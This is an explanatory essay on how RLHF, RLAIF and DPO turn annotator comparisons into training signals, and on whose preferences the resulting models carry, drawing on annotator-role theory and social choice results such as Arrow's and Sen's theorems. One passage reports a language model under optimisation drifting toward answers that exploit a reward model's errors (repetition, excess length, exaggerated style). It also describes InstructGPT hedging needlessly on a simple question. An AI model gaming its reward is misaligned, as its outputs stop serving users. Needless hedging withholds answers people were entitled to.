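# Whose Preferences? Assumptions and Disagreements in Training Language Models on Human and AI Feedback

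## How comparisons between answers train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons, fit a scoring system to them, and then adjust the language model until it tends to produce answers that score well. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a second language model picks the better answer, and the rest of the process is much the same.

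The people who compare the answers are annotators, usually paid contractors. They work from the developer's instructions, often disagree with one another, and are far fewer than the people who will use the finished model. For these reasons, the technique has attracted philosophers and voting theorists as well as engineers. They ask whose preferences the model ends up with, what should happen when annotators disagree, and whether "preference" is the right word for what an annotator's click records. Much of the argument depends on details of the procedure.

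### From a base model to a reward model

Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next word across a large body of text. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A good model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it half the time.

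*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the procedure that became standard. To build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions, the team hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Comparisons from the same ranking are far from independent. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to process each prompt's comparisons together.

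Developers ask for comparisons mostly because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, shows two models' poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no correct poem on that subject, but most readers can say which of the two they like more. The form of the question also matters. An early Anthropic interface used an eight-point scale with no middle, which forced annotators to lean one way, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena allowed ties. But almost every developer then reduces the annotator's judgment to a single bit, chosen or rejected, so strong and faint preferences look identical in the training data.

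The reward model that learns from these bits is usually a language model with a new last layer. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the score.

### What a score means

To get from choices to scores, developers rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the Bradley–Terry model puts the chance that a person prefers A at

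P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. If 70 out of 100 annotators choose A, the gap that fits their choices is r_A − r_B = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The choices determine only this gap, so scores of 0.85 and 0 fit them exactly as well as scores of 100.85 and 100. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics, that no quantity of comparisons can determine more than such differences.

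A reward model finds the gap by trial and error, adjusting its scores to reduce a penalty. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. With a gap of 0.85, the penalty is 0.36 for each of the 70 annotators who chose A and 1.20 for each of the 30 who chose B, an average of 0.61. The average is higher at any other gap, such as 0.69 at zero and 0.73 at 2, so training settles on 0.85.

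Under the formula, two comparisons can also determine a third. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the score gaps add up to about 1.69, so the formula predicts that 84% will prefer A to C. If most annotators actually prefer C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

The 70% itself is ambiguous in a more basic way. Suppose a user asks whether to confront a brother over an unpaid loan, and 100 annotators compare answer A, which recommends bluntness, with answer B, which recommends patience. Perhaps the annotators are all torn, and any one of them, asked ten times, would pick A about seven times. Or perhaps 70 of them firmly believe in bluntness and 30 just as firmly believe in patience. The developer receives 70 votes for A and 30 for B in both cases, and the formula gives the same fitted gap of 0.85. But a model that always recommends bluntness does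 little harm in the first case and fails 30 people out of 100 in the second. To distinguish the two cases, the developer would have to record who chose what and ask the same people more than once.

Statisticians have tried to add the differences between annotators back into the model. Liu and colleagues describe a common method that multiplies the score gap by a number representing each annotator's reliability. With a multiplier of 2, an annotator picks A 84% of the time; with a multiplier of 0, she chooses at random. But A is still the more likely choice under any positive multiplier, so the model treats the 30 annotators who firmly prefer patience as unreliable annotators who prefer bluntness. Other models give each person or group a separate score. The right model depends on what the developer wants to estimate (an average, a subgroup's view, one user's view), and Liu and colleagues consider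 choosing what to estimate the central difficulty, ahead of fitting a richer model.

Published agreement rates do not show whether annotators disagree a little on every pair of answers or a lot on some pairs. Ouyang and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which they call quite high for such a complex task. The rate would be about the same if every pair split the annotators 84 to 16, or if they were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. In a more informative check, the researchers divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on annotators whose choices had been used in training. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices therefore predicted other contractors' choices fairly well. However, the contractors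 all came from the same hiring channels and worked under the same instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues say that the method aligns a model with a specific group of people, mostly the annotators and the researchers.

### Training towards reward, with a penalty for drift

Once the reward model is trained, the developer no longer needs a person to judge each answer. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

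Pushed too far, this goes wrong. The reward model has only seen answers of the kind that annotators compared, and its scores for anything very different are guesses. A language model under pressure to score well will drift towards answers where the guesses are too generous. Liu and colleagues list the usual symptoms: repetition, excessive length and exaggerated style, all of which score well and read badly. So developers subtract a penalty for drift. The training maximises

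average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the starting model is the one that has already learned to imitate the written examples, the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β is a number the developer sets. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the answers varied, where otherwise the model might collapse onto a single high-scoring one.

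The exact solution to this objective gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose A and B from the earlier example are the only possible answers and the starting model produces them equally often. With β = 1, the reward gap of 0.85 makes the trained model produce A 70% of the time and B 30%, which matches the split among annotators. With β = 0.1, the odds become roughly 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never produces B, even though 30 people in 100 preferred it. Real training only approximates this solution, and real prompts have more than two possible answers, but how often a model gives the answer a minority prefers still depends partly on β, a technical setting that developers choose for other reasons.

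The procedure succeeds in producing answers that the annotators prefer. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The annotators also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### Two variations: no reward model, and no annotator

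PPO requires keeping several large models in memory and sampling new answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid PPO, which they named direct preference optimisation (DPO). They start from the exact solution just given, which expresses the trained model's probabilities in terms of rewards, and rearrange it to express rewards in terms of probabilities. The reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share the prompt, so that term cancels. The result is a Bradley–Terry formula in which the language model's own probabilities replace the scores, and developers can fit it directly to the comparisons in one stage.

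In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text and at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. It saves developers a great deal of trouble, but they still make the same assumptions about people. DPO starts from the same objective and, as Liu and colleagues note, inherits both the single scale of value and the Bradley–Terry link between that scale and annotators' choices. As in the worked example, a gap of 0.85 at β = 0.1 requires the language model to raise the odds of A against B by a factor of about 4,800.

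In RLAIF, an AI judge makes the comparisons instead of people, often by applying a written constitution. Developers then train a reward model on these comparisons or use them to optimise the language model directly. They do this mainly to reduce costs. Liu and colleagues write that, in statistical terms, the developer replaces the probability that a person prefers answer A with the probability that the AI judge does, so the outcome depends on how closely the second probability tracks the first and on the later effects of the judge's biases.

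### Preference training beside other rewards

As of 2026, preferences are one of several sources of reward. A program can produce a reward without anyone's opinion by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers used such checks instead of RLHF, because the answer to every training prompt could be checked and a learned reward model would only have added noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible and reserving learned reward models for cases such as open-ended helpfulness, where no program can determine which answer is better.

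Rubrics fall in between. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how developers break quality down into explicit criteria, an AI judge marks an answer on each, and the marks add up to one reward. AI judges therefore matter even where nobody collects comparisons. Developers can also combine both kinds of task. In the experiments of *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), mixing chat prompts with checkable ones and scoring both with a single reward model kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains in open-ended conversation.

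The big laboratories disclose less about how they train their models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could mean comparisons by people, by AI judges or by both. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that the later training of Claude Opus 4.7 aimed to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes better alignment to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Preference data thus still goes into at least one current frontier model, and written specifications now state much of what developers want from the result. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each shapes behaviour. Lambert complains that because industrial RLHF is closed,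 nobody outside can check whether a trained model reflects the instructions given to its annotators.

### What the method takes for granted

RLHF in its standard form needs four things to be true, or true enough, and each has a definite place in the mathematics.

- People hold preferences about the answers. The score r stands for something that exists before anyone asks the question.
- Comparisons report those preferences. An annotator's choice may be noisy, but the noise follows the logistic curve and does not systematically favour, say, the longer answer.
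- One score can serve everyone. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer as its inputs and has no slot for the person.
- The judge is replaceable. RLAIF puts an AI judge's choices where an annotator's used to be and leaves the rest of the calculation alone.

This is well known in the field. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the method as if there were a single human whose desires fit a single reward function, and warn that this framework departs from reality in several ways. They trace it to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that one can learn what people want by watching what they choose. Lambert also traces it to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy a few axioms.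 One axiom is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In Lambert's opinion, essentially none of the axioms hold for RLHF, since preferences shift during labelling, vary with the framing of the question, and run along several dimensions at once. This is a lecturer's opinion, and a sweeping one. Small violations of an axiom may do little damage, so the size of the violations matters more than the fact that they occur.

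### Three roles for an annotator's label

Even if all four assumptions held, a developer would still have to decide why an annotator's opinion should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons. In the extension model, annotators try to answer as the developer would, because the developer lacks the time to judge every case. In the evidence model, they give the developer new information, either about the facts or about what a community believes and values. In the authority model, their judgement binds the developer to some degree, whether or not it is correct, because they are a representative sample of the public. Coyne compares such a sample to a small legislature.

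The roles lead to different ways of running the work:

| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing annotators | People likely to judge as the developer would | For facts, people with the relevant expertise; for community views, a representative pool or people who know those views well | A random, representative sample |
| Instructing them | Ask which answer fits company policy | Ask what they know to be true, or what most people would find offensive | Ask what the system should be able to produce, or address them as representatives |
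| Checking their work | Compare it with labels the developer has prepared; agreement between annotators is also a good sign | For facts, look for agreement between annotators; for community views, neither test is suitable | Neither test is suitable, because dissent is no sign of error |
| Combining their labels | One verdict per case, with dissent as noise | For facts, one verdict can do; for community views, keep the percentages | A question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

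In the example of the brother and his unpaid loan, the meaning of the 70 to 30 split depends on the annotators' role. If they extend the developer's judgement, whichever group disagrees with the developer is mistaken, whether that is the 70 who chose A or the 30 who chose patience. If they are witnesses to a fact, the split is a decent reason to believe the majority, because by Condorcet's jury theorem the majority of a large group is very probably right when people judge independently and each is right more often than not. If they are witnesses to what the community thinks, the split is itself the finding, and recording only that A won discards it. If they have authority, A has won a vote, and whether the losers are owed anything is a moral question. Ordinary RLHF follows none of these interpretations consistently. The reward model preserves the 70% as a reward gap of 0.85, but training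 with a small β then makes the language model favour A almost every time.

Coyne finds all three roles in published work, sometimes within one project. InstructGPT is his main case of extension. Its developers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Yet they asked candidates how well they could recognise speech that is sensitive for different groups, which seems closer to using annotators as a source of evidence. A project at Anthropic in the same year, led by Yuntao Bai, let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, and Coyne classes it as evidence. It also had a channel for discussing hard cases, through which the researchers' views could still influence the annotators.

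Vague instructions make the problem worse. An annotator told to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply the company's idea of harm, her own or the public's. Coyne suspects that this explains some of the disagreement in the data. His guess is plausible, but he does not test it, which an experiment could easily do by giving comparable groups differently worded instructions. He is more concerned that a company can appear to share responsibility for the model's behavior while keeping control, if it advertises its annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public but selects them for agreement with its own staff.

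Evidence and authority can be combined. A jury, for example, has a claim to be obeyed both because it tends to find the truth and because its members are chosen at random from the public. Extension conflicts with authority, though, because an annotator can't represent the public independently of a developer who dismisses her for disagreeing. Coyne advises splitting annotation into parts and using a different role for each. Doctors might give evidence about a drug dose and a cross-section of the community about what is offensive, the developer could settle the assistant's tone, and a representative body could decide how the model handles political controversy. Coyne says that how to weigh the parts when they conflict can itself be a matter for extension, evidence or authority. That is reasonable, but it leaves open which of the three to use.

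Whether an AI judge can take an annotator's place also depends on which of the three roles the annotator fills. For extension, the judge only has to predict what the developer would say. For evidence about facts, it has to be accurate, and for evidence about a community, it has to reproduce the spread of opinion as well as the majority view. Authority is harder to transfer. Coyne allows that AI feedback may carry some authority, depending on what the judge draws on when it applies a principle. But he also says that annotators gain authority by being a fair sample of the public and because the developer agrees to be bound, and an AI judge could predict that sample's answers perfectly without being a sample of the public.

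## The case for standards set by the developer

Extension is the simplest of Coyne's three roles, since annotators only have to apply a decision the developer has already made. They don't have to resemble the public, just as copy editors who know the house style don't have to resemble a newspaper's readers.

Suppose an assistant urges a user to put her savings into one company's shares, and she loses them. If the developer wrote the standard and annotators only applied it, the developer is responsible for the advice. Coyne counts this in favour of extension. When annotators act as independent witnesses or as representatives of the public, the developer has some excuse for leaving their labels alone, and responsibility is spread so widely that perhaps nobody holds it. A standard also lets staff correct labels. If the developer forbids investment advice, a label that rewards such advice is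 a mistake that staff can find and reverse, whereas a label that only records what an annotator liked can't be mistaken in that way. One standard should also make the model's behaviour more consistent. If forty annotators each have their own idea of when an assistant should refuse, and only one labels each comparison, the model's refusals will depend partly on who labelled the examples most like the user's question.

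Coyne adds an argument from property. How a model talks affects its company's reputation, and the company may also have an interest in the model's output as its own speech. He thinks this argument weighs fairly heavily on matters of style and helpfulness, and less on other matters. Outsiders have little claim to be consulted about whether a company's chatbot sounds excited or formal.

### How OpenAI ran InstructGPT

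To screen candidates for labelling work on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first labelled some prompts and answers themselves, marking anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and checked how often each candidate marked the same ones. They also compared candidates' rankings of answers with their own. Both tests had a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. Candidates then wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven, with a soft cut-off of six. The researchers also asked candidates about recognising speech that is sensitive for different groups, because the law prevented them from hiring by demographic group. This was the only part of the screening that did not rely on the researchers' own judgement of what was sensitive or good.

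The researchers continued to guide the annotators after hiring them. They wrote detailed instructions, revised them when they proved confusing or when the researchers changed their minds about what to measure, and answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. For a while, annotators marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped that label because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the answer, and instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

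The clearest sign that annotators were applying the researchers' standard is that their priorities changed with their instructions. When they labelled training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. An answer that helped a user to deceive someone could therefore win a comparison in training and lose the same comparison in the evaluation, even if the annotators' own preferences had not changed.

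Instructions to annotators can also affect how the finished model answers. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed factors such as the weight of the ball, although the pumpkin would most likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this habit of hedging came partly from their telling annotators to reward answers that admit uncertainty. If they are right, the example supports having the developer set the standards but also shows a drawback. The researchers could trace the fault to their own instruction and change it, but consistent training had spread the fault through the model's answers.

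Ouyang and colleagues wrote the annotators' instructions and ruled on edge cases, so they said they had aligned the model to their own preferences, and by proxy to OpenAI's. But even in this textbook case of extension, the written standard was one of several influences they named, including the annotators' own judgement and the customers whose prompts made up much of the training data. For most of the project, OpenAI picked its customers from a waiting list, and the first people on it were OpenAI employees.

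The agreement rates give only modest support to the idea that screening makes annotators more consistent. The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. If the two groups judged similar material, screening did little for consistency. In an earlier project on summaries, the researchers themselves agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, so annotators had no single developer judgement to copy exactly.

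The second group preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the first. This result largely answers the worry that the model had learned only the tastes of forty people. It is weaker evidence about contested questions, because GPT-3 often failed to do what the prompt asked, and people who disagree about politics can still agree that an answer should address the question. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

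All 19 annotators who answered a satisfaction survey said the instructions made clear what they should do. This is weak evidence against Coyne's suspicion that vague instructions leave annotators unsure whose idea of harm to apply. Annotators can feel sure of their task and still be applying their own idea of harm.

### Leaving the terms to crowdworkers

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to test a training technique, not prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. Crowdworkers, mostly recruited in the United States, chatted with the company's models and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply, and in the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and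 picked the more harmful reply. The team decided which workers to keep by reading their conversations, guessing that those who wrote well and had interesting discussions would also judge well. At the time of this selection, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data.

On about 320 comparisons, crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor; chance agreement would be 50%. This is about what one would expect from a team that neither selected annotators for agreement nor defined its terms. The figure isn't strictly comparable with InstructGPT's 72.6%, which measures agreement among annotators on a different set of prompts.

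The researchers did give crowdworkers one rule, that lying isn't helpful, but crowdworkers often preferred replies containing broken web links. Those labels were wrong by the stated standard, and a developer that checked labels against its standard could have removed them. Anthropic had chosen not to check, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be as good a use of effort as a smaller, more carefully vetted one.

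The approach worked better than one would expect from the 63%. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices picked the intended answer in 86% of a separate set of test comparisons, on which people had averaged 75%. Many individual quirks presumably cancel out when a model learns from tens of thousands of labels, but shared mistakes do not. The reward model made three confident errors on the test, all of them about honesty. In the worst, it preferred a fluent account of American presidential elections that put the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538) over a reply that admitted ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, and the reward model had trained only on machine-written ones, which may explain part of the failure. But a crowd can share a bias toward confident, detailed answers, and a developer needs some standard outside the crowd to notice it.

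Later that year, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers again used crowdworkers' judgements to make the model helpful, but to make it harmless they wrote principles for an AI judge to apply. They used crowdworkers' harmlessness labels only to train models for comparison.

### Rules that an annotator can check

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind asked annotators much narrower questions. They trained Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions, on 23 short rules, including bans on threatening statements and financial advice. To write the rules, they drew on published studies of harmful language and consulted an in-house lawyer about legal, medical and financial advice. They gave an annotator one rule, asked her to try to get Sparrow to break it, and then asked whether it had.

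They also tested whether specific rules produce better labels. They collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make an earlier version of the chatbot break either a specific rule or a general rule against harmful statements. Other annotators then judged the conversations against all the rules. Agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general rule, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The specific rules also directed people's attention. Those looking for harm in general seldom tried to elicit financial advice, even though their instructions listed the rule against it.

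Coyne classes Sparrow as a case of evidence, because whether a reply offers financial advice looks like a matter of fact. But DeepMind's researchers decided that financial advice should count against the model. Sparrow's annotators were in much the same position as jurors, who find facts under a law they did not write. This division of labour suits the developer's view better than InstructGPT's screening does, since an annotator can disagree with a rule and still report accurately that the model broke it. It also makes correction easier, because, as Glaese and colleagues point out, a developer who collects a separate label for each rule can change how much each rule matters without collecting the labels again.

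Narrow rules leave gaps, though. Among 566 conversations in which people looked for harm in general, at least 19 contained harms that no specific rule covered, all involving misinformation or dangerous information. Rules about single answers also miss patterns across many answers. A chatbot can obey a ban on stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. In one test of social bias, a score of 0 means no lean towards stereotypes and 1 means always favouring them. Reinforcement learning that included a rule against stereotypes slightly raised the average score on ambiguous questions, from 0.05 to 0.10.

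### Standards in public

InstructGPT's annotators worked from OpenAI's internal instructions, which outsiders saw only because the researchers chose to publish them. Developers have since begun to publish their standards for a wider audience. In May 2024, OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, and said it intended researchers and annotators to use it as guidelines when producing RLHF data. OpenAI's staff write the document, and they rank the company's own rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and the businesses' instructions above those of users. Many provisions are defaults that businesses and users can change. On contested political and moral questions, the default is to describe the main views fairly without pushing one. OpenAI has revised the document several times, sometimes after asking the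 public for comments, but its staff decide which comments to adopt.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, wrote most of it. Colleagues including Joe Carlsmith drafted other parts, and the company sought comments from Claude models. The constitution replaced a 2023 list of principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) notes that Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for that list. The new constitution asks Claude to trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that deploy Claude, and then users, but to refuse seriously unethical requests even from Anthropic. Anthropic still keeps the final say on overseeing and correcting Claude. It says this is because current laws and norms make it the party responsible for Claude, and it claims no special wisdom. This reasoning is close to Coyne's argument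 from responsibility.

Anthropic also hopes that its own mistakes will not limit Claude's ethics. This is hard to reconcile with pure extension, under which anyone who departs from the developer's judgement is wrong. Anthropic expects some of the document to look mistaken in hindsight and plans to revise it. Claude's comments are among the material it considers, but the company decides what to revise.

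New cases will fall outside any document, however long. Caputo compares a model applying written principles to a judge who has run out of statutes and precedents and must weigh competing interests. Somebody's values then decide the case, and he asks whose they should be. On the developer's view, the company should settle the case and add the answer to the standard, which is roughly what OpenAI's researchers did in their chat room. That works as long as annotators notice the hard cases and ask about them. The staff may also need time to agree. Glaese and colleagues reproduce their own discussion of a single Sparrow reply, in which one misread the reply, a second corrected the mistake, and a third noticed a different flaw the others had missed.

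### A few authors and very many users

A few companies now write the norms for conversations with huge numbers of people who had no say in those norms. Coyne says that applying them so widely risks elitism and paternalism, and Caputo warns that decision-makers with this kind of power may act against the wishes of the public it affects.

A defender can reply that somebody has to choose, since Ouyang and colleagues think no single system can be trained to match everyone's preferences or to make compromises everyone would endorse. The defender can add that a named company is at least easier to blame than a crowd of anonymous annotators. This is a good argument for admitting that a choice was made, but it only weakly supports letting the company choose, because a public body could also choose openly and take the blame.

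The standard can also accommodate other people's values, as the Model Spec does with its adjustable defaults. Ouyang and colleagues suggest going further by building models that different groups could adapt to their own values. They add that such models could still affect people outside those groups, and that someone would have to decide which groups to represent. Users who dislike one company's norms can also switch to another company's model, but this helps little if the few companies offering models have similar norms.

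The more persuasive reply is to concede some questions to the public, as Coyne's division of annotation would require. His example is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. The election question has a correct answer, but he thinks withholding it raises questions of democratic legitimacy, which a company can't settle by citing its property rights. A defender of developer standards can accept this and still leave many other judgments to the company. Nearly half of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data asked the model to write something, and many disputes about a product description or a story concern quality more than politics. The boundary will be hard to draw, since a story can be political too, and the company would probably be the one to draw it.

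Glaese and colleagues admit that their method would enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones. They conclude that developers must address how control over the rules is decided, whether the people affected share that control, and whether they can see the rules. Publishing a standard addresses only the last of these issues.

### Who gets the credit and the blame

Researchers often describe RLHF as training on "human preferences" or "human values", which can hide who set the standards. Coyne worries about companies that advertise independent annotators while keeping control themselves. He calls this "responsibility laundering", a term he adapts from Rubel, Castro and Pham's work on "agency laundering". When the model causes harm, part of the blame seems to belong to annotators who never had control.

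This objection applies only when a developer conceals its control. A company that says "we wrote the standard, and these people applied it" is not presenting its own preferences as someone else's. Ouyang and colleagues came close to saying this, and they also denied that researchers, annotators or customers were necessarily the right source of preferences. On this point, the developer's view has an advantage over its rivals, because a company that claims to have followed the crowd or the public has to show that it gave up control.

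But being open about the standard does not establish who made each decision. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's annotators several paragraphs of instructions on how to trade helpfulness against harm, and ended by telling them to use their best judgement. If one of these judgement calls leads to a bad answer, the company can blame the annotator, and the annotator can blame the instructions. To assign responsibility, an outsider would need to see the instructions, the screening tests and a record of the labels that staff overruled. Ouyang and colleagues published the first two. Companies now publish much fuller accounts of how their frontier models should behave, but far less about the people whose labels helped to train them.

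## The case for treating feedback as a vote

Even if a company publishes its standard, explains it and accepts the blame for it, the people who use its model have still had no say in it. Some voting theorists think users should have a say. These theorists would treat each label as a vote, give annotators authority in Coyne's sense, and let anyone inspect the rule that combines the labels. People on the losing side would then at least know the procedure that produced the result. That matters because people care how others reach a decision as well as what the decision is, as Abramowitz and Mattei note in *Axiomatic Choice* (2025).

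In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should borrow from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A developer who fits one reward model to many people's comparisons is already using an aggregation rule, usually without having chosen it. An and Du (2026) make the same point about machine learning in general in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. Conitzer and colleagues expect a deliberately chosen rule to be fairer and more widely accepted, and they expect a more diverse group of people giving feedback to overlook less on questions of fact.

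### Who votes, on what, and by which rule

On this view, the electorate is everyone the system will affect. Developers can't ask them all, so they need a smaller group, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest learning from how organisers select citizens' assemblies. Alternatively, people could elect representatives, or delegate their vote to someone who may delegate it again. Small children and animals would need others to speak for them. In practice, developers have mostly recruited through crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, so they get whoever is looking for work there.

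Treating feedback as a vote also means choosing what form the feedback takes. It should be natural to give, informative about what people value, and usable in training. Open-ended comments are natural and informative but hard to train on with current methods. Asking people to sort answers alphabetically would produce feedback that is easy to give and usable in training, but it would reveal nothing about their values. Pairwise comparisons do reasonably well on all three criteria, but people could also rate answers, rank several at once, or vote on general principles.

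Listing options carelessly can change the result of a vote. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group choosing where to eat, with 52% for a Chinese restaurant and 48% for an Indian one. Then the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, and its supporters split evenly, 26% for each floor. If the option with the most first choices wins, the group now goes to the Indian restaurant. Votes on chatbot answers are prone to this problem because a model often produces the same answer in several wordings.

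The developer then has to combine the ballots. In one design that Conitzer and colleagues propose, several people rank the same answers, a voting rule merges their rankings, and the reward model trains on the merged ranking. In another, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate any answer. The developer uses it to simulate a sample that matches the affected population, then combines the predicted ratings. A developer could hold a simulated vote each time a user asks a question.

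The choice of voting rule can matter as much as the choice of voters. The table takes 23 rankings of three options from Conitzer and colleagues and applies them to the question about the brother and his unpaid loan.

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Confront him | Wait | Forgive the debt |
| 4 | Confront him | Forgive the debt | Wait |
| 9 | Wait | Forgive the debt | Confront him |
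| 4 | Forgive the debt | Confront him | Wait |
| 2 | Forgive the debt | Wait | Confront him |

The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. Forgiving wins with 25 points, against 24 for waiting and 20 for confronting. Instant runoff eliminates the answer with the fewest first places, which is forgiving, and passes its six votes to those annotators' second choices. Confronting then wins by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the answers two at a time. Majorities prefer confronting to waiting (12 to 11), waiting to forgiving (13 to 10), and forgiving to confronting (15 to 8), so the preferences form a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest majority, confronting over waiting, which leaves waiting first. All three methods are respectable, but a model trained on the winner would learn to give different advice under each.

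### What Arrow and Sen proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could avoid such trouble. He set a few conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's preferences should not form a cycle. No single person should dictate the result. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings.

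The Borda count violates independence. In the table, forgiving beats waiting by 25 points to 24. If the developer removes the advice to confront the brother, waiting beats forgiving by 13 to 10, although nobody has changed how they rank those two.

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF by treating annotators as voters and a model's answers as candidates. He concludes that no voting rule is uniquely right for a developer who wants to treat annotators equally. Two companies could hire annotators with identical views and end up with different models because they combine those views differently. An auditor would therefore need to know each company's rule, and Mishra wants companies to disclose it in the documentation they publish with a model. He would prefer that all developers agree on one rule, but admits that it is not obvious how they would.

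The example of the 23 annotators is enough on its own to justify the call for disclosure. Arrow's theorem also shows that no cleverer rule will remove the need to choose, but it does not make democratic training impossible. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual lesson for rankings is to relax Arrow's independence condition, which leaves many rules to choose from.

The other theorem Mishra uses, which Amartya Sen published in 1970, concerns private choices. Sen imagined a prude, a libertine and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Suppose each man may decide whether he himself reads the book or nobody does. The prude would choose nobody, which rules out the prude reading it.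 The libertine would choose himself, which rules out nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the libertine, which rules out the libertine reading it. Sen proved that no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and the private choices of even two people.

Mishra adapts the example to a chatbot that might describe a political party as fascist, as not fascist, or as too complicated for either label. The rankings he gives his two annotators do not produce a conflict between rights and unanimous preference, because "not fascist" respects both annotators' rights and neither of the other answers is unanimously preferred to it. There would be a conflict if the second annotator ranked "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" last.

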